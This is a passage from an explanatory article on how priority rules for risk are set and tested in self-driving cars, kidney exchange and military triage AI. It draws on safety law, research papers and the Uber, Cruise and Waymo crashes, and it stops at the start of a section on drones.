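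The second weight is three times the first and represents a test from British safety engineering, which requires people who create a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Slowing down takes the passenger 2 hours, worth $40, and removes a risk of 2 in a million, worth $28.40. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it. A safety engineer who considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit would require it, because $40 is less than three times $28.40, which is $85.20.

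ALARP is therefore partly a finite weight with a margin in favour of safety. The factor of three is an assumption, because the legal test doesn't fix a number. Unlike a plain weight, ALARP also requires the designer to show that further precautions would be unreasonable, and these may include a better camera or another route as well as a slower speed. British regulators tend to apply the test between two limits. Above the upper limit, no benefit justifies the risk in normal circumstances, and below the lower one, regulators usually ask for little further work. ALARP is therefore well suited to reviewing a design, but a planner can't repeat that review ten times a second, so it needs the resulting weight.

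Many people will still dislike the idea that enough saved minutes can outweigh a death. Some philosophers respond by capping the total value of lesser benefits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, benefits can never total more than 100, while killing an innocent person counts for −1,000. No benefit can then justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough benefit can justify up to a 10% risk of doing so.

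For a car, the bound would have to be far lower. Suppose the time, comfort and property at stake in one manoeuvre can never count for more than a ten-millionth of a death, or $1.42 at the official value. If one path carries a risk of death at least 2 in 10 million higher than another, the car avoids it even if the safer path wrecks a parked car. If the difference is only 1 in a billion, worth 1.4 cents, the car may take the riskier path to avoid scratching the parked car. Unlike a threshold, the bound doesn't treat small risks as zero, so the car still avoids them when it gains nothing by taking them.

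This seems the best way to keep what people mean by "human life first" while letting the car drive. The risks allowed for each manoeuvre can still add up over a trip, as they did under the threshold, but much more slowly because each risk has to be justified by its benefit. A company would still need to check the total. A German court might not accept even 1.4 cents' worth of risk to protect paint, so the manufacturer should ask the approval authority first.

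### Rulebooks

A real car has to respect many values besides life and time. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the company nuTonomy used to rank them. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority, and each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score. The score is zero if the outcome complies with the rule, and rises as the violation gets worse.

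The scores matter most when the car can't avoid breaking a rule. A speed rule that scores any speeding as 1 and no speeding as 0 has no influence once the car is above the limit. If the score is the number of seconds above the limit, the car will keep that time short. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies as the score, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone will still brake as hard as it can.

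Designers don't have to rank every pair of rules. They can put human safety above lane keeping without deciding whether lane keeping ranks above comfort. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more severely, the other path breaks a higher-ranked rule more severely. If neither path passes this test, the rulebook doesn't rank them, and the engineers may choose.

Suppose a man is changing a wheel beside a parked van, and the centre line next to him is solid. The car can pass him at 0.5 m without leaving its lane, cross the line by a metre and pass at 1.5 m, or wait.

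| Path | Collision | Blocked | Missing room, out of 1.5 m | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 1.0 m | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 m |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In a similar example, Censi and colleagues rank not being blocked above both leaving room and keeping to the lane, and leave those two unranked against each other. Staying in lane and crossing the line both beat waiting, because each breaks only a lower-ranked rule, while waiting breaks the higher-ranked one. But staying in lane and crossing the line are incomparable, since each breaks a rule that the other obeys. The car crosses the line if the designer ranks leaving room above keeping to the lane, and squeezes past the man if she ranks them the other way round. The researchers got the same two results when their planner had to pass a stationary vehicle.

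This ranking has a weakness when a lorry is coming the other way. Crossing the line then has a positive collision score, so the car rejects it. The car also rejects waiting, because the rule against being blocked ranks above the rule about room, so it passes the man at 0.5 m. Splitting the rule about room would prevent this. A minimum of 1 m from a person could rank above the rule against being blocked, and the extra half metre could rank below it. The car would then cross the line if the other lane were clear, and otherwise wait.

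A ranking can also put something other than life first without this being obvious. In one of the researchers' simulations, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and the car can't stop in time. When all collisions count equally, it swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more distance to brake. When collisions that are the car's own fault rank above the others, it stays in its lane and crashes at a higher speed. That ordering may help the company legally, but the people in both vehicles would probably prefer the slower crash.

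nuTonomy's working rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, in about a dozen priority groups. They placed human safety at the top, regarded nearly all the other priorities as open for discussion, and thought that engineers should not be the ones to settle those concerning safety and liability.

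### Probability and ties in a ranking

A rulebook compares outcomes in which everyone's movements are already known, but a planner has only predictions. The simplest extension is to average each score over everything that might happen, but then every moving car has a collision score above zero. Waiting has the lowest score on the top rule, so the car stays parked. The collision column above contains zeros only because somebody decided to count a small enough risk as none.

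Later work on lexical priority accepts this and tries to justify it. Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2017) argues that lexical priorities can guide risky choices. His method, as Martin Smith describes it, leaves out outcomes whose probability is below a threshold, which can vary with the stakes and the time available. Smith instead keeps every outcome in the model and discounts the improbable ones when calculating. His version can restore an ignored risk when new evidence makes it more likely, and a car whose sensors update several times a second would need that. The risk of hitting a blurred shape at the kerb may be negligible at first but significant half a second later.

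Exact ties are rare, so the lower rules in a strict ranking would almost never matter. To give them a role, a designer might again treat risks within 5% of each other as tied. Suppose three paths have risks of 10.0, 10.4 and 10.8 units and delays of 30, 20 and 10 seconds. The second beats the first because their risks count as tied and its delay is shorter, and the third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third, whose risk is 8% higher. The car therefore has no best path and might keep switching between them.

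The car can avoid this circular ranking by comparing each path's risk with the lowest risk available, instead of comparing the paths with each other. Here the first two paths are within 5% of the lowest risk and the third is not, so the car takes the second. Rounding each risk to fixed steps before comparing also works, although two nearly identical risks can then round to different values.

Censi and colleagues handle ties between rules, not between risks. When two rules have equal rank, the designer may merge them, for example by adding their scores with a weight on each. In the wheel-change case, the car would then cross the line if each metre over it had a lower weight than each metre of missing room. A designer who adopted a ranking to avoid choosing weights would then have to choose some.

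### The Tempe crash

In the Tempe crash, which killed Elaine Herzberg, the difficulty was how to act on an uncertain sign of a person. Uber's test car was travelling at about 72 km/h as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the final report of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Based on the recorded speeds, it was then about 110 m away. Braking at 1.8 m/s² from that moment, which is gentle enough for a bus with standing passengers, would have stopped it in time.

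NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why it didn't. Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a stationary object that had just appeared, even though she was walking across the road. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict her path, the prediction was that she would continue along the next lane.

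The software identified a collision as imminent only 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. It then began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second pause in which it held back braking while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had introduced the pause to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, because the system often detected dangers that didn't exist. After the pause, the car was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and slow down gradually.

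That last design choice amounts to a yes-or-no collision score. Once a crash was unavoidable, every option counted as a failure, so making the crash less severe did not improve the score. A score based on energy would have favored braking at once. Braking immediately from about 22 m away at 7 m/s², the system's maximum, would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h and, on the German curve, the risk of death from 22% to about 1%. But brakes take a moment to reach full force, and Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase. Within that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h, with a 13% risk of death.

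The worry about false alarms was reasonable, since needless hard braking can injure people. In the cat example, braking hard with another car close behind did harm equal to 16 millionths of a death. Braking that spared a pedestrian a 22% risk would be worth it even with almost 14,000 false alarms for every real person. Passengers would stop using the car long before false alarms became that common. Still, judging by these figures, a company would need a very large number of false alarms to justify the pause on safety grounds alone.

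The car could also have slowed a little when the labels began to alternate, then braked harder as the object came closer to its lane. Slowing a little for a false alarm delays the car by only a few seconds, so the planner can do it at a much lower probability that the object is a person than it would need for hard braking. A car that slowed for every uncertain shape near the road would crawl through every city, but an object that has been moving towards its lane for several seconds is much stronger evidence of danger. Uber's software had this evidence and discarded it for reasons unrelated to avoiding false alarms.

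The pause also relied on a human operator watching the road. The only operator in the car that killed Herzberg was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. Uber had recently stopped using a second operator, and the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was inactive during automated driving. After the crash, Uber changed the software to use an object's earlier positions and to brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have recognised Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

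## Build the rule into a learned driving system and test it

The three instructions for passing the cyclist only work if the car's planner calculates a separate risk for each person. Many newer driving systems don't calculate these risks and instead use a neural network to turn sensor data into a path. Engineers train the network by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its paths resemble those of recorded human drivers. No single parameter sets the weight of a cyclist's risk, so engineers can't directly change that weight from 1 to 1.5.

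The network copies the priorities in its recordings, though not always accurately. Suppose half the recorded drivers passed cyclists at 0.8 m and half at 1.8 m. A network trained to match them as closely as possible on average might pass at 1.3 m, a distance none of them chose. Other training methods can reproduce both habits, but then the car sometimes passes at 0.8 m. Recordings also contain few emergencies. A network may have learned from thousands of ordinary passes but no example of a child running out beside a cyclist, and nobody knows how it will respond to that until someone tests it.

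Designers can add a rule in three main ways. They can penalise risk during training, have a separate program check the paths the network proposes, or have a language model write down reasons for what the car does.

### A penalty during training

In reinforcement learning, a system drives in a simulator, gains points for good results and loses them for bad ones, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that scores highest. Designers can subtract points for risk, but they have to guess how many points a unit of risk is worth. Li and Okhrin instead train their system, EthicAR, to score as many points as possible while keeping the average risk of a drive below a limit the designer chooses. During training, the penalty for risk rises while the average is above the limit and falls while it is below, so the designer doesn't have to guess the size of the penalty.

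The risk cost combines three principles from the 2023 ethical planner: average risk, equality and the greatest possible harm. It leaves out that planner's cap on individual risk. EthicAR's limit applies to an average, so it doesn't stop the car from occasionally putting a large risk on one person.

Li and Okhrin trained the system on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo recorded in American cities, and tested it on 75 others. The table shows the average risk in the test, with both versions of EthicAR set to the strictest limit (0.6).

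| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Fixed penalty for everyone's risk | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| EthicAR, counting only the car's own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR, counting everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Counting everyone's risk reduced the risk to others by 82%, while counting only the car's own risk reduced it by 75%. Most of the improvement therefore came from more careful driving, regardless of whose risk was counted. The smaller differences may be noise. Li and Okhrin write that stricter limits lowered the risk in both versions, but in their results the version that counted only the car's own risk put more risk on others at the middle limit (0.157) than at the loosest one (0.119).

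In one test scene, which closely resembles the cyclist example, the car followed a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The version without a risk cost tried to overtake through a small gap, while EthicAR stayed behind. In another scene, the car and an oncoming vehicle both wanted to turn left. The version without a risk cost came within 0.4 seconds of a collision, and EthicAR kept the risk lowest.

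The points system also sets priorities. EthicAR's risk cost treats all road users equally, but the car separately earns 25 points for arriving and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. A crash ends the drive, so the car misses the arrival points too. Hitting a vehicle therefore leaves the car 35 points worse off than arriving, and hitting a cyclist leaves it 40 points worse off. By these points alone, hitting a cyclist is only 14% worse than hitting a vehicle, and no worse than leaving the road. Anyone inspecting such a system needs to check the points as well as the ethical formula.

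The test also made the task easier than real driving. EthicAR received the exact positions of nearby road users, so it couldn't miss any of them. It calculated risks to pedestrians and cyclists from their recorded paths with some random error added, information a car on the road wouldn't have. The researchers also report the risk to everyone outside the car as a single number, which could hide a smaller gain for cyclists than for drivers.

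### A supervisor that checks each path

A supervisor checks the planner's output without changing the planner. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a car stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow road. The supervisor continuously scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 for each of three people. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the cyclist wants room and doesn't want a car close behind her for long, and the driver wants to arrive. If any score falls below 0.7, the planner must look for a new path and may then use the opposite lane.

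Without the supervisor, the simulated car followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds. With it, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car crossed into the other lane, overtook and finished in 18 seconds. The supervisor could output an explanation of the change in terms people understand, which is an advantage over an unexplained swerve.

However, the scoring formulas now set the priorities. Each score falls exponentially once the car crosses a limit, such as 8 m from the cyclist. With the published settings, the policymaker's score stays above 0.7 until the car is about 1.8 m over the centre line, but the cyclist's is below 0.7 whenever the car is within about 6 m of her. Her safety score would be 0.25 for a pass at 1 m and 0.30 for one at 2 m. The supervisor therefore gets nearly the same score for a dangerous pass as for a generous one, although the cyclist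 would care about this difference most.

Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the supervisor only signals a conflict and doesn't resolve it, and that a threshold can't determine whether it is safe to pass with traffic coming. They also tested only one scene, in which a driver's impatience outweighed the lane rule after about 11 seconds. A regulator would probably want to discuss that priority.

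A supervisor seems better suited to enforcing a limit than to balancing reasons. It could reject any path that exposes anyone to more than 8 units of risk, as in the first instruction for the cyclist example, and make the car slow down if the network proposes no other path. It would need its own risk estimate, because a supervisor that relies on the network's perception will approve a path through a person the network has missed.

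### Reasons written by a language model

Some newer driving models write a short explanation along with each path, such as "slowing because a child may step out". Designers could give such a model the priority rule in plain language and ask it to apply the rule. This is appealing because a regulator or a cyclist could read both the rule and the model's explanations.

But the explanation may not be the reason for the path, because a network can learn to produce plausible explanations and good paths separately. To test this, engineers can delete the child from the explanation, keep the scene the same, and see whether the car still slows down. If it does, the explanation had no influence on its speed. Writing the explanation also takes time, so a model that needs a second per sentence could help to choose a speed for the next street but not to react to someone running into the road.

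Researchers have mostly tested language models on written dilemmas. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other learned to also consider what would happen if everybody acted as it did. They then asked both versions about self-driving cars that might sacrifice their passengers.

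Both versions approved of saving the larger number. But the self-interested version was less willing to buy a car that would do this when family members would be riding in it, much like the Americans surveyed by Bonnefon and his co-authors. The moral version gave the same answer whoever was in the car, and the original GPT-4o consistently put other people before itself.

Like other trolley cases, these dilemmas give the outcomes in advance, so the answers show very little about how a car would drive. A model could answer that saving five people over one is acceptable and still leave only 0.8 m when passing cyclists. Training on games without cars changed the answers about cars, which is a more useful finding. A company that relied on a language model for such judgements would have to repeat its tests after every update, even one unrelated to driving.

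### Inferring the weights from behaviour

Whichever method the designers use, they can measure the priorities the finished car acts on. Economists similarly infer how much people value their time from whether they pay for a faster train. In a simulator, testers can place the car between a cyclist and an oncoming van, change one person's risk while keeping everything else the same, and record when the car changes its path.

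In the earlier example, moving out from 1.2 m to 1.3 m added 8 units to the van driver's risk. Suppose testers keep that increase fixed and vary how much the move reduces the cyclist's risk, for instance by making her wobble more. The results below are invented.

| Risk taken off the cyclist | Runs in which the car moves out |
|---|---|
| 3 units | 2% |
| 5 units | 21% |
| 6 units | 50% |
| 7 units | 80% |
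| 9 units | 98% |

The car is indifferent between sparing the cyclist 6 units of risk and sparing the van driver 8, so it weights the cyclist's risk 8/6, or 1.33, times as heavily as the driver's. If the designers intended a weight of 1.5, the car should have been indifferent when the cyclist's share was 5.3 units.

Testers should then double the van driver's added risk to 16 units. A car with a constant weight of 1.33 would now be indifferent at 12 units of risk to the cyclist. If it is still indifferent at 6, it is ignoring the van driver's risk and probably reacting only to how much the cyclist wobbles. A learned system may well do this, since nothing in its training requires a constant weight.

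The same method can reveal forbidden priorities. If testers replace the adult cyclist with a child, keep the risks the same and find that the car moves out at 5 units, the car is giving the child a weight of 1.6. In Europe, that could break the ban on weighting by personal characteristics. Testers need to run the same check for clothing, skin colour and wheelchair use, and for irrelevant details such as the colour of the van.

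A weight measured this way also reflects the car's errors in estimating risk. A car that gives everyone a weight of 1 but overestimates the cyclist's risk by a third behaves the same as one that estimates correctly and gives her a weight of 1.33. If engineers later correct the estimate, she will lose the extra protection without anyone having decided to remove it, so the test has to be repeated after every update.

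### Whether the car detects children as well as adults

All of this assumes the car has detected the person. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues tested eight published pedestrian detectors on street images. The miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults.

These were research programs that looked at single camera images. Robotaxis such as Waymo's also use radar and laser scanners and observe each person many times, so their gap is probably much smaller. This is hard to confirm because no robotaxi company seems to have published its detection results by age.

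A test of a real car should measure the distance at which the car recognises each person. Testers should use the same street, light and clothing for everyone. They should also compare children with short adults, to find out whether any difference between children and adults comes from size or from something else, such as too few children in the training data. Testers need large samples to detect small differences. If a car misses 1% of adults and 2% of children at a certain distance, they would need about 2,300 crossings by each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

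### Injuries across a fleet

Once cars are on the road, injury records provide a check that doesn't depend on a simulator. Waymo publishes the largest such record, which covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares the number of Waymo crashes with any reported injury, regardless of fault, to the number expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

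| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Chance can't explain the large improvements for every group, but it could easily explain the differences between pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. With only 7 crashes, the true reduction for pedestrians could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 97%, and for motorcyclists from 63% to 92%. Three months earlier, Waymo had reported 6 crashes with pedestrians, 9 with cyclists and 6 with motorcyclists. Two more motorcycle crashes lowered that group's reduction from 84% to 82%, even though the fleet had driven 51 million more miles.

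Rear-end crashes account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The difference might partly reflect a priority, since hard braking shifts some risk to the people behind. It might also reflect human drivers running into stationary robotaxis, which planners can do little about. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because Waymo raises the human figures to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction for pedestrians would still be 89%, but the reduction for rear-end crashes would fall from 48% to 23%.

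Averages can also hide differences within a group. Suppose, for illustration, that 9 of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes would have involved children, and that 3 of Waymo's 7 did. The reduction would then be 95% for adults and 67% for children, but the table would look the same. The table also hides severity. Waymo classifies each crash by its worst injury, partly because the federal reports it uses give nothing more detailed, so a bruised cyclist and a dead one each count as one injury crash. A separate count of serious injuries shows a 95% reduction but doesn't divide them by type of road user.

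The comparison is with all human drivers in those areas, so it doesn't show whether the cars meet the higher legal standard of a careful driver. Waymo says a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The comparison also doesn't cover every kind of road, since the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026).

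### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 6 m at up to 11 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

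Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after certain collisions. This is usually sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane at night can cause another crash. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the car had wrongly registered a collision from the side. It had also stopped tracking the woman, so nothing in its data indicated that moving to protect other traffic would hurt anyone.

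A rule that put human life first would not have helped, because the planner had not detected anyone at risk. The car needed a rule for when it has lost track of someone. Suppose staying stopped in the lane carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious injury to somebody else, and driving with a person underneath is almost certain to cause one. The car should then stay where it is whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 1 in 10,000. The chance is far higher than that when a pedestrian disappears from view at the moment of an impact.

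Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a collision. In the recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. On that estimate, a fleet that drove as far as Waymo's would have between 3 and 27 such collisions. Companies therefore can't test such a rule by waiting for real collisions, and should instead stage the situation with a dummy under the car.

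Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the federal road safety regulator. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty, and another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge that it had filed a false report. Waymo's injury figures come from the same reporting system. Nothing suggests that Waymo has left anything out, but the Cruise case is a good reason for independent audits of these reports.

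### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who was crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger outside the school. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, away from the crosswalk, with other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles nearby. The child stood up and walked to the pavement, and Waymo later reported minor injuries.

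Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Electrive's *It did brake* (2026) quotes the company as adding that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car hit the child with less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it would have had with that human driver.

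The comparison seems fair as a test of reactions. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², the whole difference comes from the car starting to brake about 0.3 seconds earlier, which is plausible for a computer. But "the same situation" appears to include the same 17 mph speed, and a priority rule would have mattered in choosing that speed.

If the car had been travelling at about 16 mph and braked just as hard over the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching the child. At 12 mph, even a human who reacted as slowly as the modelled driver would have stopped in time. These estimates ignore the child's movement, but they show how much a small difference in speed can matter.

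Driving at 12 mph instead of 17 along 200 m of road takes 11 seconds longer. At $20 an hour, that delay costs 6 cents, or about 4 billionths of a death at the official American value of preventing a death. A minor injury counts as 0.003 of a death, so slowing down is worth it if it prevents at least one such injury in every 700,000 passes. At drop-off time, with children around and parked cars blocking the view, the chance of a child running out must be much higher than one in 700,000. The car was also empty, so no passenger would have been delayed.

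On these figures, the car should have been going more slowly. Waymo could reply that 17 mph was already cautious, and that many parents drive past the same school faster. That may well be true, and if so, the 14 mph comparison makes human drivers look safer than they are. The federal regulator is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at that hour. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026) describes this as the second recent investigation into how Waymo's cars behave near children.

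A simulator test based on this crash should therefore begin well before the child appears. Testers could vary the number of parked cars, the time of day and the number of children on the pavement, and record the car's approach speed. If it drives past the school at 17 mph both on a Sunday and at drop-off time, its planner is not accounting for children it can't yet detect, even if the car brakes quickly once it detects one.

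## Write priority rules for triage, organ allocation, drones and ships

The designers of a kidney exchange have to work through the same steps as a carmaker: find out what the law or official policy leaves open, choose which harms to measure, decide who counts and for how much, and specify what happens in a tie. The answers differ between fields, mostly because some systems have far more time and information than others. The car outside the Santa Monica school had to set its speed without knowing whether a child was about to run out, while a kidney exchange has a medical file on every patient and can spend hours on its choice.

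### Kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who would give one but isn't a medical match. In a kidney exchange, these patient-donor pairs trade donors. If Maria's husband can give to Tom and Tom's sister can give to Maria, both patients get a transplant. Surgeons perform all the operations in a trade at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own relative or friend has received a kidney. Trades therefore rarely involve more than four pairs. An algorithm searches the whole pool of pairs for the best set of compatible trades, called a matching.

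Policy leaves much open in kidney exchange. Most exchanges give each possible transplant a weight, which a committee often sets ad hoc, according to *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020). In the United States, the weights have depended on factors such as which hospital registered the patient and donor. The researchers tested whether they could derive weights from the public's moral judgements instead.

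They first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient an allocation policy should and should not consider. Age had the most support, with 80 mentions for and 10 against, but the instructions had used it as an example. Health habits such as diet and drug use followed (53 to 5), then general health unrelated to the kidneys (44 to 9). The researchers turned these into three contrasts, which together make eight patient profiles. Each patient was either 30 or 70 years old, had either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission.

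A second group of 289 people saw all 28 pairs of profiles and chose who should get a single kidney. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank won 94% of comparisons, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer won 6.4%. To turn the choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile a score p and predicts that profile i will beat profile j with probability

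p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The top profile scores 1, and the same patient with cancer scores 0.236, so the model predicts that people will choose the healthy patient 81% of the time (1/1.236). The bottom profile scores 0.003.

These scores measure how often people prefer one patient, not by how much, so a score of 0.236 doesn't mean the healthy patient's life is worth four times as much. Participants also never compared different numbers of patients, such as two with one profile against three with another. Freedman and colleagues therefore did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants. Their algorithm first counts every patient as 1 and finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then picks the matching with the highest total score among those that reach this number.

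Suppose a patient with blood group A, whose donor has group B, can trade with either of two pairs, each with a B patient and an A donor. Either trade gives two patients kidneys, so the scores determine which B patient gets one. But the algorithm picks a matching that helps three patients over one that helps two, whatever the scores.

This lexical priority works much better in kidney exchange than on the road, because exchanges count whole patients and exact ties occur.

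The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. The ordinary and adapted algorithms both matched about 61.7% of pairs, so the weights barely changed the number of transplants. However, the ordinary algorithm matched every profile about equally often, while the adapted one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Nearly all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood group O or the donor has group AB. For an old patient with blood group O, using the weights to break ties could greatly reduce the chance of a transplant.

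The exact size of the weights mattered very little, since the results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 to 0.993 in the same order. The two sets of weights can still produce different choices. Under the original scores, one top-ranked and one bottom-ranked patient have a higher total than two patients from the second-ranked profile (1.003 against 0.472), but under the evenly spaced numbers they have a lower one (1.993 against 1.998). Such cases evidently made little difference in the simulated pool.

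A committee should therefore focus more on whether to rank patients at all than on the exact weights. Self-driving cars in Europe are not allowed to weight lives by age or disability, but American kidney policy already takes some account of age. Participants also penalised heavy drinking more than cancer, which comes close to giving patients less weight because they are at fault. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange, and want patients, donors and doctors to help set any that are used. A lottery among the largest matchings would produce about as many transplants and treat every profile alike, so a ranking needs another justification, such as the years of life that each transplant adds.

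### Medical triage

In triage, medics with too few staff or supplies decide whom to treat first. DARPA (2022), the US military's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment to build AI that can make such decisions. It deals with difficult cases, which its manager, Matt Turek, defines as those where trusted decision-makers disagree, according to Army Technology. DARPA contrasted these cases with self-driving cars, whose algorithms "can be based on ground truth". That is fair for stopping at a red light, but there is no agreed right answer on how much room to leave a cyclist either.

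Since there is no right answer to train on, developers tune the system to a particular person. They describe each medic by a few attributes and score how strongly she shows each one. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, list four:

- how far she favours patients who are not to blame for the situation
- how far she favours her own unit
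- how much she protects herself
- whether she looks for more casualties or stays with the ones she has

Kitware, one of the contractors, describes in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* how its system uses these scores. A language model rates how well each option reflects each attribute, and a formula picks the option whose ratings are closest to the medic's scores. Suppose a thief and a bystander who tried to stop him are equally badly hurt. Treating the bystander first rates 0.9 on merit, and treating the thief first rates 0.1. If the medic scores 0.8 on merit, the system chooses the bystander, because 0.9 is closer to 0.8 than 0.1 is. In a similar case in *ALIGN* (2025), a system set to value moral desert gave priority to the person who had tried to stop a thief.

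A medic who scores 0.5 is equally far from both options. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the paper that presents Kitware's method, leaves such ties out of its accuracy score. But a battlefield medic still has to treat someone first, so the rule needs a tie-breaker, such as treating whoever is getting worse faster and drawing lots if that doesn't settle it.

The law leaves little room for merit and affiliation in military triage, because Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment. On a strict reading, a system may not put a less urgent patient first because he belongs to the medic's own unit. Merit and affiliation could at most break ties between equally urgent patients, and even that is doubtful. Measuring these attributes may help explain how medics behave, but it doesn't justify writing them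 into a system's rules.

McVay and colleagues tested the approach with 64 military medical staff, who judged AI decision-makers that resembled them to different degrees. The staff put more trust in those that resembled them more, but the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When asked to choose, they picked a tuned system over an untuned one 85% of the time.

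Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the programme's goal as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% to 85%. The medics chose between two AI systems, so their answers don't show how often they would delegate a decision to either. The programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity.

One objection to DARPA's approach is that copying one expert can't make a decision right if experts disagree. The approach allows for the disagreement, but the patient's treatment then depends on whose scores the system uses. A medic's trust in the system is a poor test of whether its decisions are right, since a medic who favours her own unit may well trust a system that does the same. If the attributes are to influence treatment, it seems better for the medical service to choose one set of scores, publish it and take responsibility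 for it.

Some disagreements are about facts, though, and evidence can settle those. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested an AI agent that sorts readings from patients monitored at home. Of 467 readings, the agent rated 105 as more urgent than most clinicians did and 38 as less urgent. Two other doctors reviewed the 17 largest disagreements and, after conferring, classified none as a false alarm, although the original majority had called 9 of them "not an issue". An agent tuned to copy that majority would have learned to miss those 9. The sample is tiny and provides little evidence about the 38 readings the agent rated as less urgent, where errors are more dangerous. Still, the result suggests that developers should use patient outcomes to train estimates of how ill someone is, and use human preferences only for questions that evidence can't settle.

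Other projects leave the decision with the medic. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* describes a drone that would help medics assess casualties but would not make decisions. Its developers warn that medics might rely on it too much or too little. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports a concern that bereaved families want to know a responsible person did their best. Keeping a medic in charge partly addresses that concern.

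### Drones that have to come down

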